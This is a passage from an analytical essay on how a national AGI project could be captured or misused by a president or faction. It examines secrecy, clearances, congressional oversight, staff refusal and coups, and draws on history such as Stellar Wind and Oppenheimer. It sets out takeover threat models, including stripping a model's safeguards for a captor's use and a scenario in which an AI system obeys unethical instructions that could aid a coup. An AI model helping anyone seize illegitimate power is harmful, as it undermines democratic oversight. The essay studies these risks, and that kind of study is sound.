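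An official might still get more than the law gives him by demanding something in return for lifting a ban. The June settlement was a mild example, because Anthropic got its models back after making security commitments. A captor could ask for something much worse, such as accounts for a few White House aides on a version of the model without safeguards.

Anthropic's record suggests that whether a company complied would depend on the demand. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions even though the Pentagon threatened to ban it. In June, it obeyed the export order within hours. It lost its most advanced products for more than two weeks as a result, but the order didn't require it to help with anything it considered wrong. A secret demand for unrestricted access would be more like the Pentagon's, but a company that refused could also lose its best products.

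It is hard for a government to hide such pressure on a private company with customers. Anthropic published its objections on the day it received Lutnick's letter, and users immediately noticed that the models were gone. A government that withheld a licence for long would have to keep explaining why, at least to investors and foreign allies.

A president who already controlled a national project could use export controls to make private companies withdraw older models that competed with the project's, leaving his opponents with weaker systems. If the project still employed foreign researchers through a private partner, he could also bar them from its newest model. The public might not hear about the second order, because the model would have no outside users to notice it go offline.

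## Classification and who is allowed to know

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company told the public the same day. The director of a classified government project could go to prison for publishing a similar order. Secrecy lets a president decide who learns what he is doing with the project, though it gives him no new power over a project he already directs.

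### How research becomes secret

The main classification rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with classification authority may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they can describe how its release might damage national security. The information must fall into a listed category, such as "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The government must also own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. Most of a private laboratory's research doesn't meet this last condition, but nearly all of its new research would if the laboratory merged into a national project.

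Some facts about private models may already be secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". Companies take part voluntarily, and the order doesn't authorise a licensing system.

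Congress has also made some private research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out and no official has seen it. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A model that designed a warhead might produce restricted data, but the definition doesn't cover AI training methods. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, researchers could break the law by discussing their own discoveries.

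The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defense agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. The office can renew these orders annually, and it has kept more than 5,000 in force in recent years. The act would probably apply to little AI research, because laboratories tend to protect their best training methods as trade secrets rather than patent them.

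### Opening a compartment

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". If the information is in a compartment, the person must also be on an access list. A compartment is usually a special access programme. Under Obama's order, six senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, can create one, as can their deputies. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary protection isn't enough. The president can authorise others to create one. The programme's managers "read in" each new person, who gets a briefing and signs a further agreement.

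Intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* explains that the director of national intelligence can let a programme's manager open further compartments inside it. Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning only people with access know they exist. If an AGI project worked this way, a captor could have a cooperative manager open a small compartment inside the existing programme instead of founding a new one.

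Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access may challenge a classification, and an appeals panel of officials from several agencies can reverse it. But an engineer can't challenge a compartment she doesn't know about, and the president can overrule the panel, even if he is using the compartment to spy on the opposition.

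The Information Security Oversight Office, a secrecy watchdog in the National Archives, is allowed to inspect special access programmes. For extraordinarily sensitive ones, an agency can allow only the office's director to inspect them. The president could also rewrite the executive order that sets these rules, since it rests on his own authority.

### What Congress learns

Committees can examine most classified work through budget documents and closed hearings. Special access programmes have stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the secretary of defense to send the defense committees, which handle military policy and spending in each house, a yearly report on each programme's purpose, milestones and cost. He must also notify them before a new programme starts. If including information in a report would harm national security, he can leave it out, but he must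 then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, usually eight people in all. These programmes are called "waived". According to Air Force guidance published by the Federation of American Scientists, members of the defense committees have access to all the Pentagon's other special access programmes.

Different rules apply to covert action, which means operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president normally reports these operations to both intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes a 1980 law that lets him limit advance notice to the "Gang of Eight" in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital American interests. The eight are the two party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Training an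 AI system isn't covert action in itself, and the law forbids covert action meant to influence American politics.

In 2022, Congress passed a reporting law for programmes that the other reporting laws missed. That law, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* in the U.S. Code, applies even to a programme set up at the president's direction.

| Kind of programme | Who in Congress must hear of it | What officials may hold back |
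|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programme | The defense committees, before it starts and every year | Details in the yearly report, if the chairs and senior minority members receive them |
| Special access programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration | The defense committees, 30 days before it starts | Even the advance notice, if the chairs and senior minority members receive the information |
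| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Advance notice to anyone outside the Gang of Eight, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Secret programme that no other reporting law covers | The four party leaders, 30 days before it starts and before any spending | Nothing, according to the statute |

A president who chose where to put a national AGI project would also influence which legislators heard about it. The U.S. Code gives the head of the nuclear agency more freedom to start work quietly than it gives the secretary of defense. Wherever the project was, the required reports would mostly cover its purpose and cost. They wouldn't have to list who had accounts on the model or what those people asked it to do.

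Congress has tried to prevent officials from restricting access further. A 2021 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programmes within the committees' jurisdiction. It doesn't mention the secretary of energy or the president.

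### What a briefed member can do

The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that members of Congress don't need security clearances but their staff do. In the most restricted briefings, members usually can't bring staff or consult a lawyer. Senator Jay Rockefeller faced these limits when he was briefed on a secret surveillance programme in July 2003. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy. An AI programme would probably be even harder for a member to evaluate without help.

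A briefed member can still object to the president, press for changes and try to cut the programme's funding, but colleagues who can't know the reason are hard to persuade. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the government couldn't prosecute him for it. His colleagues could have disciplined him, and a member who did the same today might get no more briefings.

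People who work on a programme may not be free to tell Congress about it. Aftergood (2011) reported on Air Force guidance that made it "strictly forbidden" to brief members of Congress or their staff on special access programmes without the Pentagon's approval.

### The Manhattan Project's money

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. The Roosevelt administration first paid for it from flexible funds that Congress had already approved, then put the money under vague headings in the Army's budget, such as "Expediting Production". By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide without help from members of Congress. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb, and a few senators learned of it in June. These legislators got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. In May 1945, after a congressman had threatened to ask questions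 in public, five members who worked on appropriations visited the uranium plants in Tennessee.

Harry Truman came close to finding out about the Manhattan Project in 1943, when he led a Senate investigation of war spending. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned and asked him to leave the project alone, and Truman agreed. He still didn't know its purpose when he became president on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive that evening but didn't brief him fully until 25 April, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

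A modern AGI project would be much harder to hide in the budget, especially if it cost anything like the trillions that Aschenbrenner predicted. But a captor would only need to hide one use of the project, which might take a small share of its compute for a few weeks and never appear as a separate budget item.

### Stellar Wind, 2001 to 2004

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept communications between the United States and other countries without a court order if it had reason to link one of the parties to al-Qaeda, although the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required an order. This was part of a programme code-named Stellar Wind, which the president renewed about every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) describes who knew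 about the programme.

Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the investigators that Bush personally decided every request to admit someone to the programme who wasn't involved in its operations. WBUR (2009) reported that David Addington, the vice president's counsel, could also decide these requests. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had been admitted. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. He asked the White House to admit his deputy and his chief of staff, but it didn't.

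John Yoo, a deputy in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinions alone. He completed the first in November 2001, after the programme had begun. The office normally has other lawyers check its opinions, but even Yoo's supervisor didn't know about this one. In it, Yoo argued that the 1978 law couldn't restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. He didn't discuss the steel seizure case, or a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

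The programme didn't legally need the attorney general's signature, but the signature made people more willing to take part. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said it assured him that the programme was lawful. Gonzales said it also mattered to the private companies that were helping. At first, CIA analysts wrote the threat assessments that supported each renewal without knowing how the assessments would be used. An AGI project could divide its work in the same way, so that engineers removed a model's safeguards without knowing who would use the model.

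Yoo left in May 2003. His successor as adviser on the programme, Patrick Philbin, persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, access to it. Philbin and Goldsmith concluded that parts of the programme had no adequate legal basis, and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on 4 March 2004, which left Comey in charge. On 10 March, White House officials briefed the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the consensus was that the programme should continue, but three members later disputed this. That evening, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature, but he refused.

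Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, and Gonzales certified it. The new authorisation claimed that the president's power as commander in chief overrode any law to the contrary. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the bureau from the programme and would resign if the president ordered it to continue taking part. Comey and Mueller both saw Bush that morning, and neither resigned. On 17 March, Bush modified some activities and stopped others that the department considered legally unsupported.

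This account relies heavily on the recollections and notes of the officials who objected, since Yoo, Addington and Ashcroft didn't give interviews. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, so there was probably no diversion. But for more than two years, secrecy excluded most of the people who would normally check such a programme. Even the intelligence committees' leaders and the one judge who knew about it had to rely on officials' descriptions.

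The threat to resign was powerful because three well-known officials made it together, less than eight months before an election. They could make it only because the White House had told them about the program. A president who had learned from this might look harder for a replacement who shared Yoo's opinions, or not tell the Justice Department at all.

### State secrets in court

The public learned of the surveillance from the New York Times in December 2005, and several groups sued. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned has to claim the privilege formally. If the judge accepts the claim, the plaintiffs can't use the evidence, and if the case can't continue without exposing the secrets, the judge dismisses it.

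In 2007, a federal appeals court threw out a suit against the NSA because the journalists, lawyers and academics who brought it couldn't prove that the agency had monitored them. The state secrets privilege kept them from getting the proof. People spied on by a captured AI project might face the same obstacle even after a newspaper exposed the project.

Judges don't always see the secret evidence. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when a bomber testing secret equipment crashed and three widows sued. The Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of state secrets privilege without reading the accident report. The families obtained the report about fifty years later, and it described poor maintenance but revealed little about the equipment. The privilege does protect real secrets, but a judge who relies on an official's word can't tell whether the government is withholding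 a document to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the *AI 2027* scenario project. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they fear public anger, competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and he thinks they would probably get it wrong.

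If the project's leaders succeeded, they would have unprecedented power. They could train the system to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also worries about smaller temptations. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

He expects a company's leaders to bring the president in early. If they didn't, a whistleblower might alarm the president into closing the project. A president who was already a partner would probably treat the whistleblower as a traitor. In a national project, the president would be a partner from the first day.

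Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Soviet spies did reach Los Alamos, but secrecy still kept Germany and Japan, the countries America was fighting, from learning what the project had achieved.

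He proposes that laboratories publish the scores of their best internal models, explain publicly why they think the models are safe, and let employees criticise the explanation without prior approval. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the laboratories use internally. He doesn't want laboratories to publish model weights or code.

This access is the easiest part to criticize. Some of the ten thousand might work for a rival, which could train its own model on the answers. Published scores can also help competitors by showing that an approach works. OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on it, but after the announcement it at least knew the goal was achievable. Openness might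 also reveal more to American competitors than to Chinese intelligence, which is more likely to have spies inside the project. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner but thinks the benefits are worth it.

### What a project could disclose

Much of the information that would expose someone who had commandeered the project has little to do with how to build a model. The government could publish the project's legal purpose, its total budget and the names of the people entitled to command it. It could also publish how many compartments exist, how many accounts can access versions without safeguards, and whether any of those accounts belong to White House staff. A foreign engineer would learn almost nothing useful from these facts, but the names of ordinary account holders should stay secret because they might show a spy whom to approach. The government has published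 totals before without revealing how to build a weapon. In 2010, the Pentagon announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile.

Other facts are riskier to publish. Exact figures for training compute would reveal the project's strategy, and a detailed report of a security failure could show thieves where to look. Officials could give these to cleared overseers at once and publish them later. Any published figure could be false, so someone outside the chain of command would need to compare it with the project's logs.

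Legal opinions are probably easier to publish than either. After the newspapers exposed part of Stellar Wind, the Justice Department released much of its 2004 legal reasoning while keeping other parts of the programme classified. It could have published a general version of Yoo's argument in 2001 without saying whom the NSA was monitoring or how. Other lawyers would have quickly noticed that he had left out the steel seizure case.

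## Security clearances, dismissal and refusal by staff

Nobody can work on a classified project without a security clearance, so an official who controls clearances can remove almost anyone from it. He can suspend an engineer's clearance without firing her or accusing her of anything. She then loses access to the building and the computers, and her employer can dismiss her because she can no longer do the job.

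### How officials grant and withdraw a clearance

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about her finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past. Investigators check records and interview people who know her. An official then judges the results against 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, criminal conduct and foreign influence. If he has doubts, he is supposed to refuse the clearance. Automated checks continue for as long as she holds a clearance.

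An agency can suspend a clearance immediately during an investigation that may take months. To revoke one, it normally has to follow an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995. The employee gets written reasons and may see the evidence, reply in person and appeal to a panel. But the head of the agency can withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would harm national security, and a president can rewrite the order.

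The power extends to companies. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* points out that a company may lose its eligibility for classified work if one of its officers loses a clearance. If private partners helped run a national AI project, an official could pressure one of them by questioning its chief executive's clearance.

### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

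Courts rarely ask whether a clearance decision was right, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his past drinking and his failure to disclose two gun convictions. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

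The Court ruled against Egan by five votes to three. It held that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the dismissal procedures, and whether it could have moved him to another post. The board could not decide whether he deserved the clearance. The majority reasoned that granting a clearance requires predicting whether someone might reveal secrets, and that outsiders lack the expertise to do this. Justice Byron White dissented, objecting that an employee could now lose his job over false allegations without a hearing on whether they were true.

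The *Egan* opinion also traces the president's control over secrets to the Constitution, and officials have cited it to claim almost unlimited power. Fisher (2009) argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the case was originally about what Congress had intended. The Court said that judges defer to the executive in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Goldberg, in the Yale Law Journal, cites the view that this exception allows Congress to have clearance decisions reviewed on their merits. Congress could therefore try to give an AI project's staff an independent appeal, but a president who opposed it would probably quote the opinion's constitutional passage.

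Lower courts have applied *Egan* to decisions that agencies don't call clearance decisions. Mondaq describes the case of Nathan Mowery, whom the CIA stopped considering for a post after a psychological evaluation. He claimed religious discrimination, but an appeals court held in 2022 that it couldn't hear the claim without second-guessing the CIA's view of his trustworthiness.

### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

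On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials. Most of them had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials. They included a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI.

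Trump also used clearances against employers. In April 2025 he signed an order suspending the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne, and Krebs resigned a week later. A president could use the same method to deter any defense contractor from employing a critic of an AI project.

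Several law firms faced similar orders because of their clients or the lawyers they had hired. Four sued and won in the trial courts, while others promised the administration free legal work. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance in March 2025 and also sued. According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, Judge Amir Ali ruled for him in December 2025 and restored his clearance.

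The government appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the cases on 14 May 2026. One judge asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that the government's lawyer agreed that courts couldn't review such an order. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he took the same position on revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay the president a $1 million bribe.

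Zaid's lawyer argued that his client's case was different because Trump had made the decision himself and left the agencies to carry it out. There had been no notice, investigation or individual assessment, so a court had no expert judgment to second-guess. If this argument succeeds, it will help people whom a president punishes openly, but it would do much less for an engineer whose agency opened a file, interviewed her and cited one of the 13 guidelines.

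The people who have fought clearance decisions tend to be prominent. For example, Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (August 2026) reported that Frank Kendall planned to sue over his clearance. An engineer in a secret compartment would have trouble even explaining her case, because she couldn't describe her work to a lawyer without a clearance, and the executive decides which lawyers get one.

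### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949, the committee recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman rejected that advice three months later.

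In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance after a former congressional aide alleged that he was probably a Soviet agent. The charges covered his Communist friends and relatives and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing, which began in April 1954.

The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and passed on what it learned about his conversations with his lawyers. The commission's lawyer used secret documents that the defence hadn't seen. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. But there was real evidence against Oppenheimer, who admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

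The hearing board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract expired. The majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not his advice about the bomb.

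The Atomic Energy Commission could have just stopped consulting Oppenheimer, as his friend and fellow physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out at the hearing. Revoking his security clearance wasn't necessary for building the hydrogen bomb, because the United States had already tested one in 1952. The revocation ended his influence inside the government and showed other scientists that their advice could be used as evidence against them. Hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed protests, but the laboratory's work continued.

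On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, finding that the commission had broken its own rules. She didn't reconsider whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

### Dismissing the people in charge

Congress could try to protect a national project by putting it under a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court made this much harder on 29 June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such dismissal.

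The ruling formally covers one agency, but dozens of others have similar protections. It applies most clearly to bodies that write binding rules or bring lawsuits. A commission that only ran a laboratory might argue that it was different, but the argument would be weak if the laboratory built weapons or spied for the government. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency wouldn't have.

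The Court didn't decide whether the president can directly dismiss an official appointed by a department head, such as a project director chosen by the energy secretary. He can usually order the secretary to do it instead. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. The public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. If he had dismissed the head of a secret programme, few people would have known enough to react.

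Most career civil servants have more protection. An agency must show misconduct or poor performance to dismiss them, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But in February 2026 the government's personnel office issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees whose work influences policy. The president decides which jobs to put in it, and people in those jobs can't appeal to the board. The office expected the rule to cover about 50,000 positions, roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

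Supporters of the rule say managers can't easily remove employees who obstruct an elected president's lawful policies. In an AI project, an engineer who maintains the chips probably wouldn't count as influencing policy, but the people who write the model's rules might. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the board's members at will too, so even employees who can still appeal do so to a less independent body.

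Intelligence officers have fewer rights, though some courts have enforced the ones they have. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July 2026 a divided appeals court ruled that the CIA and the intelligence director's office had to let officers appeal after losing their jobs because of diversity-related assignments. The ruling didn't give them their jobs back.

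### Whistleblowers in secret and private work

An employee of an intelligence agency who finds serious wrongdoing is supposed to report it to an inspector general. Under a 1998 law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has a week to send the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees.

In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence held back a whistleblower's complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Congress got it only after the dispute became public. Zaid was one of the whistleblower's lawyers. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later found that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice, but she didn't reinstate them.

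Federal law forbids agencies from revoking an employee's clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint. She can appeal inside the government, but the statute doesn't let her take the case to court. If she gives classified information to a journalist, she can go to prison under the Espionage Act, even if she has exposed a crime.

An employee of a private AI company who talks to a journalist may lose her job and be sued over trade secrets, but she is much less likely to go to prison. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at frontier AI developers and report dangers to the authorities or to certain managers, and it lets them sue if the company retaliates. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report internally.

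Private companies have other ways to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

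### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff overturned a decision by their board in five days. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to let him lead a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

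The threat worked because the staff could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. Microsoft had the compute and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. The employees also had a financial motive, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was unlikely to survive without Altman.

In this episode the staff defeated the board, which was supposed to supervise the chief executive, though people often cite it as evidence that a laboratory's leaders can't defy its staff. A popular director of a national project could get the same kind of support against a congressional committee, especially if employees thought the committee didn't understand their work.

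### When there is no rival employer

If the staff of a consolidated project signed a similar letter, they would have no equivalent of Microsoft to join. They could find other software jobs in the United States, but none that involved training frontier models, and they couldn't tell a new employer about their classified research. Officials could suspend the organisers' clearances before most of their colleagues had seen the letter.

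If the project's staff were federal employees, it would be a crime for them to strike. About 13,000 federal air traffic controllers walked out anyway in August 1981. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and people who hadn't joined the strike kept a reduced service running. The government employed nearly all the country's controllers, so those it fired had almost nowhere else to work as controllers. The strike failed, though it took years to rebuild the workforce.

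AI researchers would be harder to replace at short notice, because the armed forces have no reserve of people who know how to train a frontier model. The government also can't normally force civilians to stay, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Those who do stay can work slowly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines how this would happen. At first, employees stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, forcing their teams to reorganise. Customers and investors lose confidence, and eventually the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

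That outcome depends partly on the project having competitors. In a country with only one project, customers couldn't move to a better domestic model, and the remaining staff might not notice how much they had slowed down. A foreign project could still overtake it, which would worry a president who wanted to stay ahead of China. Being overtaken would matter less to a president who needed an existing model for a few months before an election.

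Refusal can be effective without mass resignations. Three senior officials made President Bush change the Stellar Wind programme by threatening to resign, and soldiers who stalled in Seoul gave the legislature time to vote. In both cases, the people who resisted had some idea of what their superiors wanted, but most of an AI project's staff might not if the work were compartmentalised.

### If AI does the research

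In June 2026, the export order against Anthropic started an argument about how far a government can control AI laboratories. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that the order could cripple American AI progress. He listed limits on the government's power over the laboratories in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, replied that automated research would let the state run the laboratories without their staff.

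jhallard makes a similar point and calls employees' leverage "a depreciating asset". Coercion can wreck a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A laboratory run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. But he doesn't know how far automation will go, and thinks the last 50 people might keep enormous leverage indefinitely.

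Anthropic published figures in September 2026 that offer a partial test. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on how well they judge such work. People supervised the work that Claude led.

The rapid increase supports Curran's prediction about where research is heading, but it doesn't show that anyone could run Anthropic without its staff in 2026, because Claude led only about a quarter of the work. Even if Claude led 95% of the research and people did only the remaining 5%, choosing experiments and rescuing failed training runs, a walkout could still delay the next model. A captor who was content with the current model would need far fewer people, mainly to keep the computers running and remove the safeguards.

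Automation could also remove the people most likely to object. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones that could later help someone stage a coup. Even if developers trained the system to refuse such instructions, a manager could have it fine-tuned to comply. If another AI system could do the fine-tuning, the manager might not need to ask an engineer.

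## Capture by a military or party faction

A general or party official who wants to take a national AI project from the country's leader has to persuade armed men and officials to follow him against the government, usually within a few hours.

### How officers choose a side

A coup normally starts with a small part of the army, and every other officer has to decide whether to join, resist or wait. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied these decisions in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), he said that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war. Each one therefore tries to join the side he expects the others to join, which game theorists call a coordination problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that Singh rejected two common views of coups, as battles and as violent elections.

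Suppose a colonel prefers the government. Backing it is worth 2 points to him if it wins, and backing a successful coup is worth nothing. Ending up on the losing side costs him 10 points, because he may be shot. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he does better by joining it when

−10(1 − *p*) > 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*

This is true whenever *p* is above about 55%. The numbers are invented, but they show why officers can support a coup they dislike.

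Coup plotters try to look as if they have already won. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup has to appear inevitable, so plotters seize the main television and radio stations and shut down the rest. On AXRP, Davidson described another method from Singh's book, in which plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander suspects that the others have agreed, so nobody objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if the other nine-tenths don't know how many of them still support the government.

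The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh overemphasizes the media, since several coups have failed after the plotters took over national broadcasting. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers made a newsreader at the state broadcaster announce that the army was in charge. But private channels stayed on the air, and President Erdoğan appeared on one by video call to ask people to go into the streets. Huge crowds did, which showed wavering officers that the coup was in trouble. The case fits Singh's theory fairly well, but it suggests that plotters now have to control far more than one station.

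### What an AI site would add

Coup plotters usually try to take the leader's residence, the defence ministry, the airport and the broadcasters. If a country had a single AI project at a guarded site, they might try to take that too. Capturing it would deny the government its best AI system, and news of the capture would make the plotters look stronger to other officers.

Using the system would be harder, because the plotters would still need working accounts and willing staff. The site might also be hundreds of miles from the capital, and any troops they sent there couldn't help them hold the capital. The commander of the site's guards would have a big advantage because his soldiers would already be inside. He might do best to stay neutral for a day and let both sides make him offers.

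No faction has yet fought over an AI project, so nuclear weapons programmes provide the closest record. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, where political turmoil threatened control of the weapons. These are nearly half of the nine countries known to have built nuclear weapons. Sokolski warns that each crisis was so unusual that practical recommendations are hard to draw from it.

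### Beria and the Soviet bomb, 1953

Lavrentiy Beria already headed the Soviet secret police when Stalin put him in charge of the atomic bomb project (on 7 August 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum). He gave up the police ministry a few months later but took control of it again when Stalin died in March 1953. He then had his own armed forces, secret files on his colleagues and the bomb project.

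The other leaders knew little about the bomb project. The historian Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* cites the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was shocked to learn that even the premier, Georgy Malenkov, had not been told about the hydrogen bomb. Malenkov later accused Beria of ordering preparations for its first test on his own authority. A former nuclear specialist said Beria had done all he could to keep the army away from the weapon. According to the historian David Holloway, there was some anxiety that Beria might use an atomic bomb, or threaten to, in a coup.

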